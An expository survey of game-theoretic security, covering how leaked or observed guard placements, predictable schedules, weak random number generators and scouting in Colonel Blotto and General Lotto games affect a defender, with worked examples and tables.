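Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested how much people learn from surveillance. Engineering students at the University of Southern California played robbers choosing one of eight doors, three of which had pirates behind them. They knew what each door was worth to both sides. Before choosing, they saw either zero, five or twenty past placements of the pirates, or the exact probability of a pirate at each door. Each started with $8, won or lost 15 cents per point, and took home about $13 on average.

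The students who saw nothing chose as if every door was equally likely to have a guard. The defender did best against them when it assumed they would do this and concentrated its guards on the doors that would look most attractive if all were equally likely to be guarded. In one of the four sets of payoffs, this raised its average result from −1.46 to 0.7.

Students who knew the exact probabilities still didn't behave like the attacker in the standard model. For one set of payoffs, the model predicted that they would all choose the same door, but only 12.5% did, the same rate as picking among the eight doors at random. Some of the other doors were nearly as good for the students, so their mistakes may have been small, but they hurt the defender because the game was not zero-sum. The defender expected 0.39 and got −2.19. With a distribution that allowed for students choosing nearly-as-good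 doors and tending to see all doors as similar, the defender got −0.33.

The zero-sum version followed the theory more closely. After five observations, when students were still poorly informed, the defender did significantly better if it assumed that they leaned toward equal probabilities. It did worse than with the minimax distribution if it made the same assumption after twenty observations or when students had seen the exact probabilities.

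### Guards who follow habits

A defender can guard each target with the right frequency and still be predictable if it doesn't draw each placement independently. In the earlier example with targets worth 3 and 1, the guard should be at the first target three quarters of the time. Suppose the guard repeats a four-day cycle, with three days at the first target and the fourth at the second. After watching for a week or two, the attacker can predict every placement. If the attacker has to strike on a random day, the defender's expected loss is 1.5, the same as if the attacker could see the guard. If the attacker can choose the day, it strikes the first target on the fourth day of the cycle and always gains 3.

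People produce subtler patterns when they try to be random. The simplest test is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. A defender with one guard and two equal targets plays the same game, because it wants the guard to be where the attacker goes. A player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time on average against any opponent. Satat explains in *Mind Reader* that people find it extremely hard to produce random sequences in their heads.

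In the 1950s, two researchers at Bell Labs built machines to exploit this. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes one made of relays that played matching pennies against people and other machines. The mathematician Claude Shannon built a simpler version and wrote a short memo about it in 1953. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that it was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a boy wins a guessing game by judging how clever his opponent is and predicting the opponent's next move.

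Shannon's machine sorted each round into one of eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched sides between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the player then stayed or switched. If the player had done the same thing the last two times, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random. For example, if a player tended to switch after two losses, the machine would soon start predicting the switch.

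Shannon's machine could reportedly beat most people (*what writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me*, 2025). Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020) and confirmed that Shannon's beats Hagelbarger's. They also wrote a simple predictor that beat both. These contests show how well one program exploits another, so they are weaker evidence of how predictable people are. The algorithm in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) instead models the player's reasoning directly, continually revising its predictions using a theory of how many steps ahead people think.

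Even a mild habit in a guard's schedule can help an attacker. Suppose a guard with two equal targets spends half the time at each, but tends to avoid repeats and switches on 70% of days. An attacker that only counts days at each target will find no pattern and succeed half the time. One that knows where the guard was yesterday, but not where the guard is today, can strike yesterday's location and succeed 70% of the time. This is a good reason to have software draw the schedule, as ARMOR does, and to discourage officers from adjusting it by feel.

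An attacker that bets on patterns risks being exploited itself, because a defender that works out its prediction rule can set up a false habit and break it at the right moment. An attacker that randomizes optimally avoids this risk but can't profit from the defender's habits.

### A random number generator started from the clock

Software can also be predictable. Most programs produce random-looking numbers by applying a fixed calculation to a starting value. Anyone who knows both can reproduce the whole sequence.

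In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic solved a well-known puzzle that depended on this weakness. The puzzle concerned ECDSA, the most widely used elliptic-curve standard for digital signatures, which verify that websites and software are authentic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted ECDSA in 2000 with a list of recommended curves, each of which depends on a 20-byte number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve with a secret weakness. The suspicion had some basis, since *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator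 Dual_EC_DRBG.

The most popular theory about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory. The model found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator standard on Unix systems, and its starting value was the time on the computer's clock.

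The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result with a new program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The method initializes drand48 with the time in seconds and reads the output in 20-byte blocks. It tests each block as a seed and rejects it if the resulting curve is unsuitable. The seed for P-256, one of the most important curves, is the 1,842nd block after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. It is still unexplained why the method yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the agency published.

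A 20-byte number has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, far too many to search. But if it was generated from the clock time in seconds during 1997 or 1998, there are only about 63 million times to check, and an ordinary computer can try them all. People had spent years guessing at sentences before someone suspected the clock, which made the search easy.

Finding the seeds made the curves more trustworthy. It didn't break anything, since the seeds had been public for 26 years and the security of the curves never depended on keeping their origin secret. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a theoretical method for planting a weak curve that needed 70 bits.

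A guard schedule generated by the same kind of program would be much more vulnerable, because its future draws have to stay secret. Suppose the defender in the example with ten equal targets and four guards started drand48 from the clock at some moment in the past two years and has used its output ever since to choose among the 210 placements. An attacker that knows the software can compute the schedule for each of the 63 million possible starting times and compare it with the placements it has observed. A wrong starting time has a one in 210 chance of matching the placement on any given day and about a one in 1.9 billion chance of matching on four days in a row, so four days of observation would usually be enough to identify the right one.

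From then on, the attacker could calculate every placement in advance, and its chance of success would rise from 60% to 100%. If it could check only one target a day, it would need about a month. To prevent this, the defender must use a generator built for cryptography, choose a starting value from too many possibilities to search, and keep that value as secret as the placements.

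## When part of the placement leaks

An attacker who sees even a small part of today's placement can do much better than one who knows only the probabilities. The size of this advantage depends on the share of targets that are guarded and on what the state of one target reveals about the others.

### The value of a few looks

Suppose the defender places *k* guards uniformly at random among *n* equal targets, and the attacker can check *m* targets before it strikes. Assume the checks are free and accurate and no guard moves before the attack, although in practice checking may alert the defender and the results may go out of date. The attacker's best plan is to check targets one at a time and strike the first unguarded one. If every target it checks is guarded, it strikes one it hasn't checked.

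This plan fails only if *m* + 1 targets all have guards, namely the *m* that the attacker checked and the one it struck. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*n*, *m* + 1) groups of *m* + 1 targets, and for any placement, C(*k*, *m* + 1) of them have a guard at every target. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

1 − C(*k*, *m* + 1)/C(*n*, *m* + 1).

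With ten targets, four guards and one look, the first target is guarded with probability 4/10. If it is, the second is guarded with probability 3/9. The attack fails only if both are guarded, which has probability 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13.3%.

| Looks | Success with 10 targets and 4 guards | Success with 100 targets and 90 guards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 27.3% |
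| 3 | 99.5% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 41.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 70.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 91.7% |

In the smaller game, the guards stop 40% of attacks if the attacker sees nothing and 13.3% after one look, so one look removes two thirds of the gain from randomization. In the larger game, with 90 guards on a hundred targets, the attacker needs seven looks to remove half of the gain and ten to remove two thirds, though the first look still nearly doubles its chance of success. An attacker that keeps looking until it finds an open target needs 1.6 looks on average in the smaller game and 9.2 in the larger one.

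Having more targets hardly helps the defender if the share of targets with guards stays the same. With 400 guards on a thousand targets, an attacker with one look still succeeds 84% of the time. In large games, the attack fails with probability close to (*k*/*n*)ᵐ⁺¹.

No other distribution does better against this attacker. Suppose the attacker works through the targets in a uniformly random order. Whatever the placement, the first *m* + 1 targets are equally likely to be any group of that size, so the attack succeeds with the probability in the formula. The attacker can therefore secure that probability without knowing anything about the distribution, and uniform placement prevents it from getting more. Pearson (1982) gives a general method for reducing zero-sum games with symmetries like this one to smaller games with the same value.

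There is no such simple formula for unequal targets, but the defender's expected loss can still be bounded. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) studies a player that knows its opponent's distribution and also gets a noisy observation of the opponent's actual choice. In a security game, the defender's expected loss then lies between its loss to an attacker that knows only the distribution and its loss to one that sees the whole placement. This holds only if the defender accounts for the leak when choosing its distribution.

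### What one target reveals about the others

A look lets the attacker switch targets if the first is guarded, and it also changes the odds at the unchecked targets. In the game with ten targets, finding a guard at one lowers the chance of a guard at each of the others from 40% to 33%, because three guards remain for nine targets. If each target instead had a guard with probability 40%, independently, an attacker with one look would succeed 84% of the time. So the option to switch accounts for 24 of the 26.7 percentage points that the look adds to the attacker's chance of success, and the correlation between targets accounts for only 2.7.

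Correlation matters much more when the defender uses few placements. In the earlier example where the four guards stand side by side on a ring, one look guarantees that the attacker succeeds, and correlation accounts for 16 points.

Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, prove that a defender who always uses a fixed number of guards can't completely avoid correlation between targets. The probabilities that each target is guarded must add up to the number of guards. If the attacker finds a guard at one target, the probabilities for the rest must add up to one less than that number, and if it finds the target open, they must add up to the full number. Learning whether a target is guarded therefore reveals something about the others, unless its state was already certain.

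They give an example with two rangers who protect four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A standard algorithm achieves the desired coverage by mixing just three patrol plans. A poacher who watches one particular area in the morning can then always find an open area in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, the rangers must be following the third plan, which leaves two areas open in the afternoon. If nobody is there, they are following one of the other two plans, both of which leave the same area open in the afternoon.

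Computer networks can have the same problem. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, describe a small network with two short routes to a critical machine and one long route. An intruder gets through 80% of the time on an open short route and 35% of the time on the long one, and the defender can protect only one point. They consider only fixed deployments, on the grounds that randomized ones are often hard to run in practice. An intruder that knows the deployment then takes an open short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender protected one of the two short routes at random, with equal odds, an intruder that knew only the odds would succeed 40% of the time. But an intruder that could check either short route first would learn which one was open and succeed 80% of the time again.

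### Four targets and two guards

In the 2015 paper on information leakage, Xu and colleagues use a small zero-sum game to show that coverage probabilities aren't enough to describe a good defense. Two guards protect four targets. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For target 3 or 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Without leakage, the best coverage probabilities are 2/3 for each of the first two targets and 1/3 for each of the others, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

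Now suppose the attacker can always see whether target 1 has a guard. The defender can achieve the coverage by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and targets 3 and 4 otherwise. If the attacker sees a guard at target 1, it knows that 3 and 4 are open and strikes one of them, so the defender gets −1. If target 1 is open, the attacker strikes it and the defender gets −2. The defender's average is −4/3. It would do better to guard targets 1 and 2 every day in full view, which would give it −1.

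The second distribution has the same coverage probabilities but uses all six pairs of targets. The defender guards targets 1 and 2 together with probability 10/27, 3 and 4 together with probability 1/27, and each of the other four pairs with probability 4/27. An attacker that sees a guard at target 1 no longer knows where the other guard is. The defender gets −1/3 in that case and still gets −2 when target 1 is unguarded, for an average of −8/9.

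The best distribution changes the coverage as well. It always keeps a guard at target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there. The other guard is at target 2 with probability 5/9 and at targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The defender then gets −1/3.

The same idea works in the game with ten equal targets. If the defender knows that the attacker can look only at target 1, it should always guard that target and place the other three guards at random among the remaining nine. The attacker then succeeds 66.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% if it can choose which target to look at.

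Knowing where the leak is can therefore help the defender a great deal, but being wrong about it hurts the defender badly. The table gives the defender's expected payoff in the four-target game for each distribution, including the case where the attacker sees target 2 instead of target 1.

| Distribution | No leak | Attacker sees target 1 | Attacker sees target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards at 1 and 2, or at 3 and 4 | 0 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
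| All six pairs, same coverage | 0 | −8/9 | −8/9 |
| One guard always at 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −13/9 |

The third distribution is the best of the three if the defender is right about the leak and the worst if the leak is at target 2. The second is never worse than the first.

### Computing a defense against leaks

Xu and colleagues consider two models in which the attacker observes at most one target. In the probabilistic model, each target leaks with a known probability, which experts might estimate from the nature of the site. In the adversarial model, the attacker chooses which target to watch and succeeds with a known probability.

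In both models, the defender needs to keep track of pairs of targets. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the probability that targets *i* and *j* both have guards. As before, *c*ᵢ is the coverage probability of target *i*, and *A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ are what the attacker gets from striking target *j* when it is guarded and when it is open. If the attacker strikes *j* whenever it finds a guard at *i*, those occasions contribute

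*A*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ + *B*ⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *x*ᵢⱼ)

to its expected payoff, because *c*ᵢ − *x*ᵢⱼ is the probability of a guard at *i* and none at *j*. If it strikes *j* whenever it finds *i* open, those occasions contribute

*A*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ) + *B*ⱼ(1 − *c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ + *x*ᵢⱼ).

For each observation, the attacker picks the target that gives it the most. The defender chooses the pair probabilities to minimize the attacker's total, weighting each leak by its probability. These expressions are all linear, so this is again a linear program. With 20 targets and ten guards, it needs only 210 single and pair probabilities to describe a distribution over 184,756 placements.

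Many sets of pair probabilities don't correspond to any real distribution. With one guard, for instance, *x*ᵢⱼ must be zero for every pair of different targets. Xu and colleagues prove that optimizing over the sets that are possible is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses the known hard problem of finding the *k* points in a network that have the most links among them. If each point is a target and each linked pair scores one when both ends have guards, the highest-scoring placement of *k* guards solves that problem.

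If only a few targets can leak, the program needs to track only the pairs that include one of them, and an efficient algorithm exists. Otherwise, the defender can keep the coverage probabilities that would be best if nothing leaked and look for a less revealing way to achieve them.

### Spreading the defense over more placements

Security software often turns coverage probabilities into placements by comb sampling. It represents each target as a strip whose length is the target's coverage probability, lays the strips end to end and cuts the line into *k* pieces of length one. It then stacks the pieces in rows, draws a vertical line at a random position and guards the *k* targets the line crosses. This gives every target the right coverage, but it produces at most *n* + 1 different placements for *n* targets.

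For ten equal targets and four guards, comb sampling uses only five of the 210 possible placements. It never guards targets 1 and 2 at the same time, so an attacker that can check target 1 before striking always succeeds. The attacker strikes target 2 if target 1 is guarded, and target 1 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues suggest shuffling the targets before each draw. This keeps each target's coverage probability the same and makes a very large number of placements possible. With ten equal targets, all 210 placements become equally likely, and the attacker's chance of success after one look falls back to 86.7%.

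Their other remedy is maximum-entropy sampling. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. Here it is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all placements, where *p* is the probability of each placement. The program uses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that give the required coverage. In that distribution, every target has a weight, and the probability of a placement is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it guards. The program can therefore go through the targets one at a time and decide whether to guard each, without listing all the placements.

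The advantage of maximum entropy is that the defender doesn't have to know where the leak is, but it doesn't always give the best protection against a particular leak. In the four-target game, it gives the defender about −0.91 when the attacker sees target 1, slightly worse than the −8/9 from the distribution over all six pairs.

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on payoffs from the Los Angeles airport and on random zero-sum games with 20 targets and ten guards. One leaking target caused a large loss even when the defender used the optimal distribution for that leak. The optimal distribution lost about half as much as ordinary comb sampling in the random games and about 65% as much with the airport data. Losses were larger when the attacker chose the target to watch. When only five of the 20 targets could leak, the optimal distribution did almost as well as if there were no leak.

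Shuffled comb sampling and maximum entropy gave nearly identical results, and both were close to optimal in the random games when any target could leak. Both took seconds per game, while the optimal method took about three minutes. Since shuffling is a very small change to existing software, it seems worth doing where guards can cover any combination of targets.

### When the look comes before the attack

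The 2017 paper extends maximum entropy to guards who move, which is harder because the possible placements depend on the routes the guards can take. Finding the maximum-entropy distribution is intractable in general, but Xu and colleagues give efficient algorithms for small numbers of patrollers and for air marshals on round trips, and a faster approximate method for other cases.

In one set of tests, two patrollers moved among nine areas over nine periods. The attacker saw some of the areas in the first period and struck in the last. Even when the attacker saw six of the nine areas, the defender lost little compared with no leakage. The standard algorithm, with the same coverage probabilities, did steadily worse as the attacker saw more areas.

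These results look much better than the 86.7% in the game with ten targets because the attacker looks too early to get a second choice of target. It can only use what it saw to predict where the patrollers will be later, and random movement gradually makes that prediction useless. If the attacker could look just before striking, maximum entropy would help far less. The attacker in these tests also watched randomly chosen areas, while a real one would presumably choose the most revealing ones.

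For air marshals on 100 flights, the standard algorithm used 53 different assignments on average, while maximum-entropy sampling produced 99,997 in 100,000 draws. The gap in performance widened as the marshals covered a larger share of flights, because the standard algorithm could reach the right coverage with fewer assignments. At the time of the paper, the air marshals' software developers were testing maximum-entropy sampling before deployment.

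Xu and colleagues also compared maximum entropy with the optimal method from 2015, in games with 20 targets and six stationary guards. The optimal method was better only when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. It was worse when the defender was wrong about the leak, or when the attacker tricked the defender into expecting a leak that didn't exist.

In one kind of patrol, seeing the patrollers doesn't help the attacker. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2019) considers patrollers who walk around a fence while an attacker waits at some point on it. Suppose an attack takes an hour and the defender can afford one patrol every two hours on average. If a patrol passes exactly every two hours, the attacker can start as soon as one has gone by and finish before the next. If the defender instead tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to send a patrol, every attack has a 50% chance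 of meeting one, whatever the attacker has seen, and the defender couldn't do better even if the patrollers were invisible.

This works because the limit on patrols applies only to the long-run average, so a patrol now doesn't make one in the next hour any less likely. But when a single guard has to walk from place to place, their current location limits where they can go next. Alpern and Katsikas (2019), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, find that an attacker who sees such a guard leave can improve its chances by waiting the right length of time before striking.

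Unpredictable movement can also make a patrol less efficient. In *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020), a robot following the most unpredictable route on a small grid sometimes stays where it is. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) balances the entropy of a patrol against how much an attacker could gain between visits. It recommends more randomness when the attacker would face a heavy penalty if caught.

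### Leakage measured in bits

An informant may be able to tell the attacker more than whether one target has a guard. In *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, Alon, Emek and colleagues measure a leak in bits, where each bit answers a yes-or-no question about the whole placement. They study zero-sum games that the defender either wins or loses. Suppose the defender wins with probability *q* if nothing leaks. If the attacker knows the defender's distribution over placements and can then choose *b* questions, the defender wins with probability at most *q* raised to the power 2ᵇ, whatever distribution it uses. Each leaked bit squares this bound.

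To see why, suppose the attacker picks an attack that the defender stops with probability at most *q*. It then picks a second attack that is stopped by at most a fraction *q* of the placements that stop the first. It continues this way, choosing each new attack against the placements that stop all the earlier ones, until it has a list of 2ᵇ attacks. The probability that the placement stops every attack on the list is at most *q* raised to the power 2ᵇ. If at least one attack gets through, *b* bits are enough to identify one that does.

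With equal targets and uniform placement, *b* bits help the attacker as much as 2ᵇ − 1 looks. Two bits can identify an open target among any four, if there is one. Three looks do as well, because the attacker can strike the fourth target if the first three are guarded. In the game with ten targets and four guards, two bits therefore raise the attacker's chance of striking an open target to 99.5%. With 90 guards on a hundred targets, three bits raise it from 10% to 58%, and five bits to 98%. Seven bits always suffice because the attacker needs to know only one open target, while describing the whole placement would take 44 bits.

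Alon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the defender. If the defender uses its ordinary best distribution and the attacker's chance of success without a leak is ε, then leaking *b* bits can raise that chance to at most 2ᵇε. With 90 guards on a hundred targets, two leaked bits can raise the attacker's chance from 10% to at most 40%, and the actual figure is 34.8%. The guarantee is useful only when the defense is strong and the leak is small.

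In other games, the distribution that is best without a leak can be a poor choice when there is one. In one of their examples, the defender has nine options. Without a leak, its best strategy is to choose between two of them by coin toss, which wins half the time. But one leaked bit tells the attacker which of the two the defender chose, and the defender then always loses. If the defender instead chooses evenly among the other seven options, it wins 3/7 of the time without a leak and at least 1/7 of the time with one bit leaked.

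The defender may do much better if it learns the attacker's questions before choosing its distribution, as when it knows which target the attacker can see. Alon and colleagues show that in some large games, a leak of this kind hardly lowers the defender's chance of winning until the number of leaked bits gets close to log₂ log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of placements. A few more bits reduce that chance to zero. The threshold grows extremely slowly with *N* and is only about 5.5 bits for 17 trillion placements.

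## Scouting in Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games

In the security games discussed so far, a guard always stops an attack, so an attacker that sees where the guards are only has to find an unguarded target. In a Colonel Blotto game, the attacker must also outnumber the defender wherever it attacks. Scouting therefore helps only if the attacker has enough forces to use what it learns, and a defender can make up for being seen by adding forces.

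Suppose two sides with equal forces fight over *n* equally valuable battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the defender wins ties. If both sides allocate their forces simultaneously, each wins half the battlefields on average. If the attacker sees the defender's allocation first, it can give up the most heavily defended battlefield and win the other *n* − 1, as in the earlier example with three battlefields. With ten battlefields, the defender keeps five on average if its allocation is secret and only one if the attacker sees it.

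A defender with more forces loses less. Suppose it has 20 units for ten fields and the attacker has 10. If the attacker can see the allocation, the defender's best allocation is two units on every field, and the attacker can win four of them. With any uneven allocation, the five weakest fields hold fewer than ten units in total, so the attacker wins at least five. If the attacker can't see the allocation and the defender randomizes well, the attacker wins 2.5 fields on average.

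### Budgets that hold on average

Colonel Blotto games are hard to solve when the budgets are unequal. The defender can't choose the amount for each field separately, because a unit sent to one field is missing from another. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), Gross and Wagner's two-field solution remained the state of the art until 2006, when economist Brian Roberson solved the game for any number of equally valuable fields.

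*Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008) requires each side to keep to its budget only on average, so each field becomes a separate contest. In this General Lotto game, a commander with ten units may send twenty on one occasion and none on the next.

In the single-field case, a defender has an average of *R* units and a weaker attacker has an average of *B*. The defender's best strategy is to draw the size of its force uniformly between 0 and 2*R*. An attacking force of size *y* in that range then wins with probability *y*/(2*R*). Each unit adds the same amount to the attacker's chance, so the attacker can't win more than *B*/(2*R*) of the time, however it varies the size of its force. It can achieve this by drawing uniformly from the same range with probability *B*/*R* and otherwise sending nothing. An attacker with half the defender's budget therefore wins 25% of the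 time. If the attacker is stronger, it wins with probability 1 − *R*/(2*B*).

With several fields, the same formulas give the share of the total value that the attacker wins, regardless of the number of fields and their individual values. Paarporn and Marden consider them accurate for ordinary Colonel Blotto games with about ten fields or more. With fewer fields, they can overstate the weaker side's share. For example, on a single field with exact budgets, the larger force always wins, whereas in the General Lotto game the weaker side can still win sometimes by sending nothing on some occasions and a large force on others.

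For exact budgets in whole units, *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) builds on Hart's approach. It uses an intermediate game in which each side divides its units into piles and chance decides which piles meet. This game has the same value as Colonel Blotto because a commander can assign the piles to fields at random.

All this assumes that the attacker wants to win as many fields as possible. If one breach is enough, as in many computer networks, Paarporn and Marden show that the defender does only as well as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of fields. With ten fields and equal average budgets, the defender keeps all ten only 5% of the time. Its best strategy is to send the same randomly drawn amount to every field, while the attacker puts everything on a single field chosen at random.

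### One field with scouts

Brethouwer and colleagues add scouts to the General Lotto game. The defender chooses the size of its force, and with probability *u* the attacker learns that size exactly before it moves. The attacker then either matches the force and wins, since it wins ties in this version, or sends nothing. Otherwise, it chooses blind. The attacker's average budget covers both situations, so it can save units when it is blind to use when it knows the defender's force.

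The attacker's chance of winning is

- *B*/*R* if *B*/*R* ≤ *u*
- (*u* + *B*/*R*)/2 if *u* ≤ *B*/*R* ≤ 1
- 1 − (1 − *u*)²/(2(*B*/*R* − *u*)) if *B*/*R* ≥ 1.

In the middle case, the attacker is weaker than the defender but has enough forces to match every force it sees. The defender draws uniformly between 0 and 2*R*, as it would without scouts. The attacker matches each force it sees, which uses *uR* of its budget on average. When it sees nothing, it draws from the same range as the defender with probability (*B*/*R* − *u*)/(1 − *u*), which uses the rest of its budget, and otherwise sends nothing.

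The proof shows that each side can secure the same result. If the attacker used its whole budget blind, it would win with probability *B*/(2*R*) against the defender's uniform draw. Sending *x* units blind wins with probability *x*/(2*R*), but matching a force of size *x* that the attacker has seen always wins. The scout's report therefore adds 1 − *x*/(2*R*), which averages one half over the defender's draw. Reports arrive with probability *u*, so they add at most *u*/2, and the attacker can't get more than (*u* + *B*/*R*)/2.

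The attacker can also guarantee itself this much. It wins whenever it sees the defender's force. When it is blind, it wins at least half of the times it sends a force, whatever the defender does. Its total is therefore at least *u* + (*B*/*R* − *u*)/2, which is again (*u* + *B*/*R*)/2.

If *B*/*R* is less than *u*, the attacker has more reports than it can act on. The defender should then send exactly *R* units every time. The attacker needs *R* units for each win, with or without a report, so it can't win more often than *B*/*R*. The attacker's best strategy is to send nothing when it has no report and to match a fraction *B*/(*uR*) of the forces it sees, regardless of their size.

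The defender stops randomizing in this case because variation would let the attacker fight only the smaller forces. Suppose the attacker has half the defender's budget and sees every force. If the defender still drew its force uniformly between 0 and 2*R*, the attacker could match every force smaller than about 1.41*R* and ignore the rest, which would use its average budget of *R*/2 and win 71% of the time. If the defender always sends *R*, the attacker wins 50% of the time.

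A defender weaker than the attacker has to gamble. If the attacker has twice the defender's budget *R* and sees half of its forces, the defender should send nothing two times out of three and otherwise draw a force between 0 and 6*R*. The attacker matches every force it sees and draws from the same range when its scouts miss the force. The defender wins only if it sends a force, the scouts miss it and it is larger than the attacker's, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 8%.

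The table gives the attacker's chance of winning for three ratios of forces.

| Chance that the attacker sees the force (*u*) | *B*/*R* = 0.5 | *B*/*R* = 1 | *B*/*R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 83.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 91.7% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

### How much scouting can add

Scouting can at most double a weaker attacker's chance of winning, from *B*/(2*R*) to *B*/*R*. The effect is much larger in the security game with 90 guards on a hundred targets, where seeing the whole placement raises the attacker's chance from 10% to 100%, because ten targets are always open and the attacker needs only one. In the General Lotto game, the defender can send the same number of units every time so that a scout never finds a weak force.

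A weaker attacker also stops benefiting from scouting once *u* reaches *B*/*R*. An attacker with half the defender's forces wins 50% of the time whether it sees half of those forces or all of them, because seeing half already lets it commit every unit to a fight it is sure to win. Brethouwer and colleagues see something similar in Ukraine, whose allies supply it with excellent intelligence that it doesn't always have the forces to use. Many other things affect the war, so the comparison illustrates the result without testing it.

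An attacker at least as strong as the defender has no such limit. Every improvement in scouting helps it until it sees everything and always wins.

### The exchange rate between information and strength

A defender can compensate for being seen by adding forces. If both sides have equal forces and the attacker has no scouts, the attacker wins half the time. To hold the attacker to that rate, the defender needs a third more forces if the attacker sees a quarter of them, and twice as many if the attacker sees half. Doubling is still enough if the attacker sees more than half, or even everything.

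The rate is worse for a defender that was already weaker. Without scouts, a defender with half the attacker's budget wins 25% of the time. To win that often against an attacker that sees everything, it needs 4/3 of the attacker's budget, or 2.67 times its original budget.

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, reached the same exchange rate from a different model. Their defender has some resources that the attacker can observe in place and others that it allocates at random and out of sight. They compare anti-virus software, whose capabilities are well known, with intrusion-detection systems that a defender keeps moving around a network. If the defender has *R* hidden units and the attacker has *B*, the number of visible units that would do the same job is

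- 2*R* if *R* ≥ *B*
- 2*B*²/(2*B* − *R*) if *R* < *B*.

Hidden units are therefore worth at least twice as much as visible ones when one kind replaces the other completely. The ratio grows without limit as *R* gets smaller, because visible units achieve nothing until they outnumber the attacker's total, since the attacker can otherwise outbid the defender on every field. A mixture can still make sense if visible units are cheaper. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) examines whether a player can gain by announcing a commitment to one field.

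Brethouwer and colleagues compare how much small improvements in scouting and in strength help the attacker. When *B*/*R* is between *u* and 1, seeing one more percentage point of the defender's forces helps as much as adding units equal to 1% of the defender's budget. When *B*/*R* is below *u*, more scouting doesn't help. When the attacker is stronger than the defender, scouting helps more than added strength. For example, if *u* is 0.5, an attacker with twice the defender's budget gains five times as much from a percentage point of scouting as from the same percentage in forces.

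They also consider an attacker that has to buy both its forces and its scouting. Suppose a force as large as the defender's costs 1, perfect scouting costs *c*, and partial scouting costs proportionally less. If *c* is less than 1, the attacker should buy some of each even when its budget is small. If *c* is greater than 1, it should buy only forces until its budget passes a threshold, and some of each after that.

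When *c* is 2, that point comes at a budget of 1.5. Above that, the attacker should spend all additional money on scouting and even give up some forces to buy more. With a budget of 2, it does best to spend 1.33 on forces and the rest on scouting, which gives it a one-in-three chance of seeing the defender's force. This wins 78% of the time, compared with 75% for forces alone. With a budget of 3, it can match the defender's strength, be certain of seeing the defender's force and always win, whereas forces alone would win 83% of the time.

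These figures assume that each additional piece of information takes the same amount of resources to scout. Brethouwer and colleagues note that a rough picture usually takes far fewer resources than the final details. If the amount needed rises steeply enough as the picture nears completion, no attacker has the resources to see everything, and even a much weaker defender will sometimes win.

### Several fields

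Brethouwer and colleagues extend the game to fields that differ in value and in how likely the attacker is to see the force there. Each side first divides its budget among the fields without knowing the other's division. The two sides then play the game with scouts on each field separately.

A defender that is stronger than the attacker should protect closely watched fields more heavily. If the chance of being seen on a field is greater than *B*/*R*, the field should get twice as many units relative to its value as one where the chance is smaller. Suppose an attacker with half the defender's budget sees everything on one of two equally valuable fields and nothing on the other. The defender should send two thirds of its forces to the watched field. The attacker then wins 37.5% of the total value. If the defender split its forces evenly, the attacker could put everything on the watched field,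 win it every time and get 50%.

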